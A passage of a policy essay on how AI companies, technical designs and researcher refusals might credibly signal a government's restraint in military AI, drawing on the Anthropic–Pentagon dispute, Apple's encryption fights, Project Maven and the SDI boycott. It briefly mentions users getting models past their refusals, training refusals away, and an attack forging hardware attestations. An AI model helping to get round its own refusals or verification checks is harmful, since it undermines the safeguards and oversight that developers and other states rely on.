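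These figures understate what the company risked. Anthropic was much smaller in February, and the figure of less than 1% comes from a prospectus published after the government had told its agencies to stop using Claude. That figure also leaves out contracts the company might have won later. Hegseth had also threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Mint reports that the company still warned of "material revenue losses" in the prospectus. Nolan adds that it thought customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

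The loss Anthropic expected when it refused is better evidence of its sincerity than the loss it eventually suffered. By that measure, the refusal was a fairly costly signal. A company that did not care about the limits would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms, as Anthropic's competitors largely did. Goodwill from customers and employees who approved of the refusal may have offset some of the loss, and an insincere company could have wanted that goodwill too. But refusing for the sake of publicity would have been a large gamble.

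The refusal is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would keep a promise that threatened its main business. In the same week, it gave up the pause pledge, and keeping that pledge could have meant losing its place among the leading developers. A foreign government should therefore expect the company to accept a serious but survivable loss for a promise it cares about, but not assume it would accept any loss, however large.

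The company's refusal cannot serve as a costly signal of the American government's restraint, because the government tried to remove the limits and could quickly turn to other suppliers.

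## Pledges a company could not break even if ordered to

A company that has posted a bond can still obey its government and lose the money. Some proposed arrangements would make it impossible for the company to obey. If they work, *r* no longer depends on the company's willingness to refuse or on a sympathetic judge. Apple has tried both refusing an order and making itself unable to comply.

### Refusing an order and being unable to obey it

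In February 2016 a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI open the iPhone of Syed Farook, who with his wife had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The help included disabling a feature that could erase the phone's data, according to DW's *Apple refuses court order* (2016). Apple's *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) called the demand unprecedented and a threat to customers' security.

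Apple could have obeyed the order by writing a weaker version of the iPhone's system software and signing it with the secret key that iPhones require. Customers were therefore relying on Apple's willingness to fight in court. They never learned whether Apple would have won, because the FBI dropped the case on 28 March, saying it no longer needed Apple's help (Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018)). Apple never complied, but the government got into the phone without it. Fortune (2018) reports that an outside vendor had a technique for opening the phone ready by 16 March.

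Since December 2022 Apple has also offered an optional feature called Advanced Data Protection for iCloud, its online storage service. Users' own devices generate and store the encryption keys, so Apple cannot read the protected data even when it receives a lawful request (Martin 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Threatening Apple's managers would achieve nothing because they do not have the keys. The European rule that exporters of personal data should keep the keys in Europe relies on the same principle.

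### Britain's order to Apple

A government can forbid a company from making itself unable to hand over data. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act lets the home secretary do this by issuing a technical capability notice, which orders the company to maintain access to the data.

After receiving such a notice, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new British users in February 2025. Apple said at the time that it had never built "a backdoor or master key" to any product and never would. It kept that promise in the narrow sense that it built no backdoor, but new British users lost the feature that had made the promise so hard to break.

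Apple said it could not automatically switch off the feature for existing British users and would give them time to do it themselves, according to a statement that Muffett, a security specialist, quotes on his blog. The change has to start on the user's device because the keys are stored there.

A court filing from August 2025 stated that the original order would give the British government access to iCloud users' data anywhere in the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. That month Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times then reported a new order, issued in September. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance, recounts this sequence in a judgment of 19 November 2026 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and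 Johnson (2026)). It adds that it dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and that Apple brought a second in July 2026.

The November judgment confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple a notice. Officials had argued that even confirming this would damage national security. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the full hearing is expected in the first half of 2027, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026). TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reports that Advanced Data Protection remains unavailable in Britain, though iMessage and FaceTime are still end-to-end encrypted.

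According to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*, Apple denies that the Act lets the government dictate which security features a company offers. If the tribunal agrees, any company in Britain may lawfully make itself unable to comply with an order; otherwise, a minister could make it abandon that design.

Apple also had two advantages in its dispute with Britain that an American AI company would lack if its own government gave the order. Apple could withdraw a feature from one country and keep it everywhere else, and it had the support of the US government, whose pressure apparently led to the British concession of August 2025.

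### Splitting keys and weights among countries

A company can divide a secret so that no single holder can use it. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7. The company chooses a slope at random, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives one custodian the point (1, 10), another the point (2, 13) and a third the point (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find 7 where x is zero. One custodian alone learns nothing, because he could draw a line from his point to any number. Real systems use very large numbers and remainder arithmetic to make this exactly true. With more complex curves, a company can require three or more custodians to act together.

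The threshold involves a trade-off. Suppose there are five custodians in five countries. The home state can get the share of any one of them with a chance of 0.2, and each has a 0.1 chance of being unavailable or unwilling when the company has a good reason to ask. If the custodians behave independently, the results are:

| Shares needed, out of five | Chance that the home state gets enough | Chance that the company cannot get enough |
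|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.41 |

Custodians in countries that depend on the home state for their defence might all give in together. The chance of compulsion would then be close to 0.2 at every threshold. A rival state would want at least some custodians outside the home state's alliances, but the home state would be least willing to accept those.

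Splitting a secret among custodians in several countries works better for encryption keys than for model weights. Computers in different countries can generate a key in pieces without ever assembling it. But a company that trains a model has the complete weights, and a foreign custodian cannot confirm that the company deleted every other copy. To run the model, the operator must also reassemble the weights in readable form in its chips' memory. Methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for the largest models.

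The company could instead place different layers of the model in different countries and send the intermediate results from one site to the next. If three sites are 50 milliseconds apart, producing each word fragment takes at least 0.15 seconds, so an answer of 1,000 fragments takes at least two and a half minutes. That might be tolerable for research but not for a chatbot, and the company would still have to prove that no complete copy of the model remained.

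Splitting the key that authorizes software updates is more practical. If Apple had needed three foreign custodians to sign iPhone software in 2016, a court order to Apple alone would not have produced a signed update. An AI company could likewise require custodians to sign changes to a model's safeguards, and run the model on hardware that refuses unsigned software. A foreign state could check that the custodian on its territory held a share of the key and had to approve each change. The home state could respond by banning the transfer of key shares abroad, replacing the hardware, or ordering the company to build a second system without custodians.

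### Operation by a foreign company

A company can also license its software or weights to a separate foreign operator with its own shareholders, staff and data centres, and give up remote access to the system. In France, S3NS, a subsidiary of the defence company Thales, operates Google's cloud technology, and Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini own, operates Microsoft's. To qualify for the highest French security label, a provider can be no more than 24% owned by any one non-European shareholder and no more than 39% by all of them together.

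The host government can inspect the operator's share register, premises and network connections, and its courts have power over the staff. But the operator still needs updates and replacement chips, which the home state can cut off. The home state could also use export controls to stop the company from delivering the weights at all, as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models suggests.

Operating a model abroad protects foreign users better than it restrains the home state, because the developer normally keeps the original weights where the home state can still reach them. It would bind the home state only if the sole copy of the weights were abroad, and then the home state would have to trust the host not to seize it.

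Patell and Guest propose a version that uses this risk as collateral. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States broke a promise of restraint, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An aggressive United States might try to retake them by force, but it would have to strike its adversary and the host at the same time. A company could similarly place its own chips abroad, but its government could forbid this.

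Crypto AG shows why being based in a neutral country is not enough to guarantee a company's independence. The Swiss company sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments, many of which preferred a supplier outside both Cold War blocs. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought it through a foundation in Liechtenstein and rigged many of the machines so they could read the customers' messages. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept its own until 2018. Journalists in the United States, Germany and Switzerland published the story in 2020.

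Most of Crypto AG's employees did not know who owned it, so they could deny the rumours sincerely. In 1992 Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, on suspicion of spying and held him for nine months. Several governments then suspended their contracts, but Iran was soon buying from the company again. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the firm. Relying on Swiss law or neutrality would therefore have made customers no safer than relying on the company's word. They needed to test the machines themselves or trace the ultimate owner, and both were difficult.

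### Proof of what a machine is running

Remote attestation lets an outsider check what software is running on a computer he cannot visit. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key inside each chip. When the computer starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The outsider sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprint. The random number proves that the reply is new, and the signature proves that the reply came from a genuine chip. If the fingerprint matches a program that independent experts have examined, the outsider knows that the computer is running that program.

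Apple has used this method commercially since 2024. Its Private Cloud Compute service handles some AI requests from iPhones, and a phone sends data only to servers that prove they are running software Apple has published for inspection. Apple designs the chips, however, so customers must still trust it to certify only genuine ones. A foreign state using Nvidia or Intel hardware would likewise have to trust an American company.

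The method is also vulnerable to anyone with physical access to the machine, including a home state that seizes a data centre. The manufacturers do not promise protection against someone with that access. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail with less than $1,000 of equipment. By tapping the memory of Intel and AMD servers, they extracted signing keys and could forge attestations, including those that protect AI work on Nvidia chips.

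Other methods can show which model produced an answer. In May 2025 the American start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on computers contributed from around the world. The company could not trust the contributors, so it checked compact fingerprints of their machines' intermediate calculations to confirm that they had run the right model. But the checker needs a copy of the weights, which a frontier company would not give to a rival state. An earlier method, zkLLM, avoids this with a mathematical proof that reveals nothing about the weights. The 2024 zkLLM paper reports that a proof for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model took just under 15 minutes.

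These demonstrations concern one model or one declared service. A treaty inspector would also have to show that nothing else was running. In a 2025 study of how states might verify AI agreements, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. They consider facilities with thousands of advanced chips and say that some of the necessary technology does not exist yet or has not been rigorously tested. In February 2026, Patell and Guest also described the technology as being at a relatively early stage.

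No rival governments are publicly known to have tested such a system on each other's frontier models. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage proposes starting with high-profile trials on commercial systems, based on the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. He also suggests neutral auditors, who could confirm a claim without passing on the evidence behind it. This would help protect trade secrets, but both sides would still have to agree on an auditor they trust.

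### Notices that lapse

A company can regularly publish a statement, called a warrant canary, that it has received no secret order of a certain kind. If such an order arrives, the company can sometimes warn outsiders by no longer publishing the statement. This relies on the legal theory that a government may forbid a company to speak but may not force it to lie. No American court is known to have settled whether this theory is correct.

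This is the easiest of the four designs to adopt, because the company needs nobody's cooperation. It is also the weakest, because it prevents nothing. A foreign state can check only whether the canary statement has appeared. Suppose the chance of a secret order in a given year is 0.1. The chance that the canary lapses is 0.8 if there is an order and 0.1 if there is none, for example because a cautious lawyer removed it. After a lapse, the chance that there was an order is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or about 0.47. If the statement appears, the chance is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.81), or about 0.02.

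Real cases have been similarly ambiguous. Apple wrote in 2013 that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which then let American agencies collect business records in secret. Apple's later reports omitted this statement, but the Justice Department had changed the rules for reporting such orders, so Apple may have dropped it without receiving one. In 2016 Reddit dropped a similar statement, and its chief executive said he had been advised not to comment either way.

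A state can close this gap by law. Since 2015, Australia has made it a crime to reveal that certain warrants for journalists' data do or do not exist. In Britain, recipients of technical capability notices are under gagging orders, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. Yet Apple's withdrawal of its encryption worked much like a canary, because millions of users could see the change. The government could not easily have hidden the change without forcing Apple to advertise protection that no longer existed.

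A company that constantly receives secret orders, as large American providers do under Section 702, cannot use a warrant canary for them. A company also cannot warn of something it cannot observe, such as the military's use of an installed copy of Claude.

### Foreclosure guarantees

Patell and Guest apply the idea of inability to the state itself. They use "foreclosure guarantee" to mean an act after which it would be difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten an adversary's survival, even if its AI would otherwise allow it to. A rival that was sure of the guarantee would not need to judge American intentions.

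Developers could provide the guarantee by removing dangerous abilities from their AI systems, such as the ability to design decisive new weapons. This is hard because such abilities may emerge as models become better at everything. Developers could instead make the systems refuse to use these abilities, even when their operator asks. This is also hard because users can often get models to do what their developers tried to rule out, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away with little compute.

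One of the more modest proposals is to write respect for other states' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how a model should behave. The government could make the rule harder to remove or evade by requiring a public process for changes, audits whenever someone removed it, and tight limits on access to models without it. Even a specification that officials could evade would be some evidence of what they valued. A company could adopt the rule on its own, but under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, it could lose defense work for training a military model to refuse orders that violate it.

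Patell and Guest also discuss chips with built-in mechanisms that stop AI systems from acquiring certain capabilities. They cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop. Even with such chips, a system with no obviously threatening ability might still help with ordinary research that later produced a weapon.

They include specifications and hardware limits in a near-term package, but describe an absolute guarantee through specifications as much more ambitious. They call three other mechanisms speculative. One is escrow, including the chips held abroad. Another is the active shield, a weapon that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Such weapons would need to make up a large share of the arsenal, and their sensors would have to be impossible for either side to deceive. A limit on where a weapon works would be easier to build, since the weapon would only have to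 determine its location and not who started the war.

The third is automatic degradation, in which a first strike would trigger the loss of the attacker's own assets, for instance by cutting power to its military data centres. Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China rejected the step as invalid, so making the penalty automatic did not end the dispute over whether it had been properly triggered.

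### Rebuilding, hiding and correcting a system

All these designs constrain a particular system, and a state with enough chips and engineers can build another, with help from company staff who already know how they trained the first. If rebuilding takes six months, a foreign government gets at most six months' warning, and only if it notices the work. That can still be valuable in a crisis that lasts a few weeks, but it is much less useful to a rival that fears the state's intentions will change slowly over several years.

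A state could also hide a second system. Patell and Guest write that adversaries would need to be confident about the systems they know of and confident that no others exist. The latter might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States, including at military sites. Brundage suggests paying whistleblowers who expose secret data centres or false claims about military AI. A company can do neither, since it can open its own buildings to inspectors but not its government's.

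AI systems that help build their successors create a further difficulty, because a guarantee would have to include a rule that each system will help only with successors that carry the same guarantee. Patell and Guest consider this extremely challenging. Even if it worked, it would carry serious risks, because the same technique could lock in badly chosen or malicious principles.

The danger of losing control over a model is also the best reason for a company to avoid such designs. A company may discover after release that a model helps users make weapons or pursues goals its developers did not intend. If five foreign custodians must approve a correction, the chance that the company cannot get their approval is 0.41, as shown in the table above. Requiring only three approvals removes most of that risk but makes compulsion easier.

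A partial solution is to let any one custodian suspend the model but require signatures from several to change its safeguards. The company could then halt a dangerous model at once and argue about the repair later. But a hostile custodian could also halt it without good reason, so no government would rely on such a model for its defence. The design is therefore more plausible for a commercial service than for military AI, the kind a rival fears most.

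A home state that permits one of these designs gives a rival some evidence that it is restrained. Suppose a restrained government has a 0.3 chance of permitting the design and an aggressive one has a 0.1 chance. A rival that initially put the probability of restraint at 0.4 should raise it to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.06), or about 0.67, after seeing the permission. But an aggressive government that knew of a hidden copy or a forged signature would lose nothing by agreeing, so its permission would not be evidence of restraint.

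## Refusal by AI researchers and engineers

A government that takes over a company's models, or orders the company to change them, still needs people who can do the work. In the United States, priority orders under the Defense Production Act can bind a company but do not extend to contracts of employment, so its engineers can still resign. If enough of them did, the company could not carry out the order even if its managers wanted to. The staff can therefore raise *r*, the chance of successful resistance, without the managers' help.

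### Belfield's account of bargaining power

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) explains why AI staff had this kind of influence in the late 2010s. It uses a definition from labour economics, in which each side's bargaining power depends on how much it can make the other lose by refusing to agree and how well it can bear its own losses.

By that measure AI specialists were strong, because companies struggled to replace them. Estimates of the talent pool ranged from about 22,400 people to 300,000, so they almost certainly differed on whom to include. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Some were also willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. Belfield quotes Demis Hassabis,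 the head of DeepMind, advising researchers in 2019 to "vote with their feet".

Belfield also describes employees as a veto player, meaning a group whose agreement is necessary for any change. In 2020 few American AI companies did research on autonomous weapons. He argues that changing this required the consent of the government, managers and employees, and that the government and managers seem to have forgotten about the employees. The weakness of this argument is that a government needs only one company whose staff are willing, not the consent of employees at every company.

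He acknowledged other weaknesses, including that few technology workers belonged to a union and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. He expected universities to train more specialists, which would reduce each one's bargaining power unless demand grew as fast. Members of a larger profession might also agree on fewer things.

### When a refusal can restrain a state

Suppose a military project needs 100 specialists and 1,000 people have the skills. The project runs short of staff only if more than 900 of them refuse. Even if half refused, which would be extraordinary, there would still be 500 candidates for 100 posts. Refusal is more effective when very few people have the skills. If ten people understand a technique and the project needs eight of them, three refusals are enough to leave it short.

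Refusals also have to be coordinated across companies, because when four suppliers decide separately whether to refuse a contract, at least one almost always ends up taking it. Engineers at all four could jointly promise to leave any employer that takes the contract. Each board would then face the same threat, so the four decisions would no longer be independent.

A joint promise to refuse is hard to arrange because nobody wants to be the only one to keep it. Suppose an engineer's payoff from refusing is 5 if enough colleagues join her, and −10 if too few do and she loses her job. If *p* is the chance that enough join, she refuses only when 5*p* > 10(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2/3. An engineer who thinks the chance is one half will keep working, even if most of her colleagues privately feel as she does.

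Legal protection would make refusing less risky, but AI researchers and engineers have little of it. Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and the military work at issue is usually lawful. In nearly every American state, an employer may dismiss someone for declining a lawful assignment. British law protects strikers only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or duties, so a strike over a customer's conduct could be unprotected. The South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that in 2024 current and former staff of the two companies complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies.

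Another state also has to know about a refusal to be reassured by it. Foreign officials can read an open letter or a resignation, but they cannot see whether a classified team has replaced the people who refused. They also have to guess how long the refusal would last, since engineers who decline drone work in peacetime might volunteer for it after an attack on their country.

### Project Maven

In March 2018, The Intercept (2018) and the technology site Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. By May, nearly 4,000 Google employees had signed a petition asking the company to cancel the contract and never take on military work again, according to Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018). About a dozen resigned. The petition warned that Maven would damage Google's "ability to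 compete for talent", as quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Staff Quit Over Military Drone Project*.

On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told her staff that the company would not renew the 18-month contract when it ended in March 2019. Google then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violated international norms. In October it dropped out of the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract.

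This is the clearest success on record, but Google gave up little. Press reports put the contract's initial value to Google at about $9 million, when its parent company's yearly revenue exceeded $100 billion. Google also kept working on Maven for nine more months, and The Intercept reported that Google had not promised to turn down other military AI contracts.

The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Palantir, an American data-analysis company that sells largely to governments, became the main contractor, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on the company's Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion. A foreign general would therefore have been wrong to conclude in 2018 that American engineers had halted AI targeting.

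Google's restraint did not last either. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* notes that Hassabis co-wrote a blog post about the change. By then he ran the part of Google that builds its Gemini models, and the researchers he had once told to vote with their feet worked for him.

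### The boycott of Star Wars research

American scientists had tried a much larger refusal in the 1980s. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), known as Star Wars, was President Reagan's plan for a missile defence partly based in space. In the spring of 1985 its managers invited universities to take part and soon received about 3,000 inquiries. Opponents responded with a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", the text of which the American Physical Society has preserved.

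Within a year, 6,500 scientists had signed the pledge, including 57% of the faculty of the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. Kogut later counted nearly 7,000 signers, more than 3,800 of them senior faculty, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*. He was one of the organizers, but an independent 1986 poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the physicists' professional society also found nearly two opponents of the Star Wars programme for every supporter, Physics Today (1986) reports. A rival group of scientists who favoured the programme had about 90 signatures.

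More than 500 British scientists also refused the money, according to The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI*, and a trade union campaigned to keep contracts out of British laboratories. No AI protest has matched this scale of coordination across institutions and borders.

Even so, some researchers accepted the money. Although 57% of the best departments refused it, the rest had not, and hundreds of other departments were free to apply. Defence contractors and government weapons laboratories did most of the programme's research, and universities did only a small part. People in those laboratories would have risked their jobs by boycotting the programme, and critics asked them only to sign a letter to Congress. Both supporters and opponents told the Los Angeles Times that the pledge would probably not cripple the programme, though critics hoped it would slow the funding.

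Congress approved less funding than Reagan wanted. For 1987 he asked for roughly $4.8 billion and got about $3.2 billion. The scientists' arguments may have contributed, but Congress was also worried about the budget deficit and existing arms treaties, and nobody can say how much difference the pledge made.

Because the boycott was public, it also tests whether a refusal reassures a rival. In October 1986, after thousands of people had signed the pledge, Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik. Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine its missile defence research to the laboratory for ten years, and the talks collapsed over this demand. He evidently did not think that the boycott by American professors would limit the research in this way.

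### Letters and briefs in the Pentagon dispute

When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026, several hundred Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking both companies to hold to the same two limits as Anthropic, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. They accused officials of playing the companies off against each other, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signers were trying to raise *p* in the earlier example.

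| Month in 2026 | Action | People | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Letter asking Google's chief scientist for Anthropic's two limits | More than 100 at Google | Google signed with the Pentagon in April |
| February | "We Will Not Be Divided" | Nearly 900 at Google and OpenAI by 10 March | OpenAI signed on 27 February, Google in April |
| March | Court brief for Anthropic | 38, mostly from Google and OpenAI | Anthropic won in one court and lost in another |
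| April | Letter against Google's classified contract | About 600, later about 1,000 | Google kept the contract |

*Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the employees who signed the court brief, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, did so as private individuals. Courts can weigh their arguments, but the brief did not commit any of them to quit.

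The protests changed some of the wording of OpenAI's contract but did not take its models away from the military. At least one senior employee resigned, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

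Google's staff got less. A legal researcher told Nolan that OpenAI's contract appeared to include at least some guarantee about surveillance, while Google's did not and required the company to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use. The protest also involved a smaller share of staff than in 2018, when nearly 4,000 signatures represented almost 5% of the parent company's roughly 85,000 employees. In 2026, a thousand signatures represented about 0.5% of some 190,000.

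In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, describes a petition in which more than 250 colleagues asked Dean to fight the Pentagon deal. Turner thought Dean might succeed where a thousand people could not, because he was important enough to force limits on the contract by threatening to leave. The deal contained no binding restrictions, so Turner later guessed in Transformer, an AI policy publication, that Dean had made no such threat. Turner left in June. Dean left in August, but no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon.

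Turner may be right about Google, but Dean could not have stopped the Pentagon from getting AI for its classified networks. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google and seven other companies with agreements for AI on those networks.

More researchers left in October. Paul (2026) reports in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* that one of them, Andreas Kirsch, wrote that staff were afraid to speak because their contracts forbid public criticism of the company. Another, Sofia Liguori, had worked on routing electricity through power grids. Biddle (2026) describes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* how, before she left, she began a one-person strike the day after Google announced the classified deal, using a mixture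 of sick leave and holiday to stop work for a time. HR NEWS reports in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* that she later said the staff should have gone on strike together.

Refusing military work has become harder since 2018, partly because the military now uses general-purpose models. An engineer could decline to work on Maven and stay at Google. But anyone who improves Gemini also improves the version the military uses, so a researcher who objects has to leave the company or stop working on its main product. DeepMind employees who sought union recognition in May asked for an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. That right would help someone assigned to a targeting system far more than someone who works on the general model.

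### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list saved that day, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows that 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

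The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The signers also did not threaten to stop working. Anthropic's chief executive signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. It was therefore a petition to the state, and staff and management largely agreed on it.

The share of employees who signed the open letter gives an idea of how far a refusal might spread. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, or roughly 4% of the three together. Many were senior, including OpenAI's chief scientist, so losing them would hurt the companies more than losing the same number of typical employees. But they had signed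 a mild request that their employers supported, and presumably fewer would give up their jobs.

The statement's reasoning also explains why the signers turned to Washington. They wrote that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) concludes the same about the laboratories. A researcher who accepts this has little reason to refuse by herself, since the work would move to a competitor.

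### Layoffs, clearances, visas and shares

A former Google engineer who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs have weakened employees' influence, and that Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. Amazon also announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, roughly 4% of its corporate workforce (Fortune, 2025). Such cuts probably frighten ordinary engineers more than leading AI researchers, whom competitors still want to hire, but a mass protest needs both groups.

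Only people with security clearances can work on classified systems, and most of those who apply have already accepted military work. Colleagues without clearances cannot see what the systems do, so they may not know whether there is anything to refuse.

Many AI researchers in the United States are on temporary visas. Someone on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Resigning in protest could therefore mean moving their family abroad.

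Stock grants initially discourage employees from resigning but can later make it easier. Companies typically hand over stock in stages over about four years, so an engineer with an $8 million grant who resigns after two years gives up $4 million. Once she owns her shares and can sell them, however, she can afford to leave on principle, and Belfield counted such savings as a source of strength. A company that has recently gone public may therefore find it unusually hard to keep its most experienced staff.

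### When AI does the research

Automation undermines the scarcity of AI researchers and engineers on which Belfield's account depends. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These are the company's own figures, and it used its own models to make the ratings.

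If AI could do 80% of the work in the earlier example, the project would need 20 specialists instead of 100, and more than 980 of the 1,000 would have to refuse. A researcher at DeepMind told Nolan that automation had already made it harder to mount the kind of resistance that ended Google's part in Maven.

The example overstates how far the change has gone, because writing code is only part of research. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks, but people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully, according to Help Net Security. People also decide what to work on. While people are still needed, a small group of experts could have considerable power if nobody else understood the system, but the state would also have fewer people to recruit, vet and keep loyal.

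A model can also decline tasks, as Claude has done, but its developer can retrain it to comply, which an employer cannot do with engineers. A model cannot resign and tell a newspaper what it was working on, so a state that replaced engineers with AI would also lose potential witnesses.

### Researchers in China

In China, an intelligence agency could still demand help from an engineer who had resigned to avoid giving it, because the National Intelligence Law binds individuals as well as companies. China's constitution has not included a right to strike since 1982, and the state permits only one trade union federation.

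Leaving China has also become harder. In March 2026 the authorities questioned two Singapore-based founders of the AI start-up Manus about the company's sale to Meta, then barred them from leaving the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* reports that by May Beijing was restricting travel by researchers, executives and founders at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Rules that took effect on 1 July also restrict companies' ability to send technical staff abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* calls the passport requirement an informal exit ban without judicial review, but predicts that enforcement will get harder as the number of people affected grows into the thousands.

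These measures remove the threat that would worry the state most, that a researcher might take her skills to another country. They do not force anyone to build weapons, and a researcher at a Chinese company can probably still move to a firm that makes shopping software. They also suggest that Beijing considers these people hard to replace, so Chinese researchers would have bargaining power if they could act together.

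In 2019, many Chinese programmers joined an online campaign against working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. No comparable public refusal of military AI work in China is known. Because of censorship and secrecy, this absence is weak evidence about what researchers think, and some may quietly avoid such projects. Quiet refusals might slow a weapon's development, but they could not reassure American officials, who would never hear of them.

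### A check on only one side

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that engineers would block an aggressive order in the United States, and a 2 percent chance in China. The American figure could give a Chinese planner some reassurance, but an American planner would see that the restraint applies almost entirely to his own side. He might also fear that engineers would refuse defensive work, since they often cannot tell what a classified project is for.

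The American government therefore has a reason to remove this check, and that reason grows stronger the more reliably engineers refuse. It can buy from several companies, insist on contracts that permit any lawful use, rely on cleared staff and automate more of the work. A rival that sees these steps should expect the engineers' influence to shrink. It may also wonder why Washington wants to reduce that influence, although a government that planned only to defend itself would probably do the same.

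Researchers could avoid the imbalance by coordinating their refusals across borders. In April 2018, fifty of them announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university, because they feared its new centre with an arms company would develop autonomous weapons. Belfield recounts that KAIST soon said it would not develop them. The signers gave up little, since they only had to stop collaborating with one foreign university. A similar agreement between American and Chinese researchers would require both groups to refuse their own governments, and the Chinese signers would take a much greater risk.

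## Company pledges as deniable signals from a government

A rival learns little about a government from engineers who defy it, but could learn much more from a pledge that the government had quietly asked a company to make. Such a pledge would be a deniable signal, a message sent through another party so that the government can later disown it.

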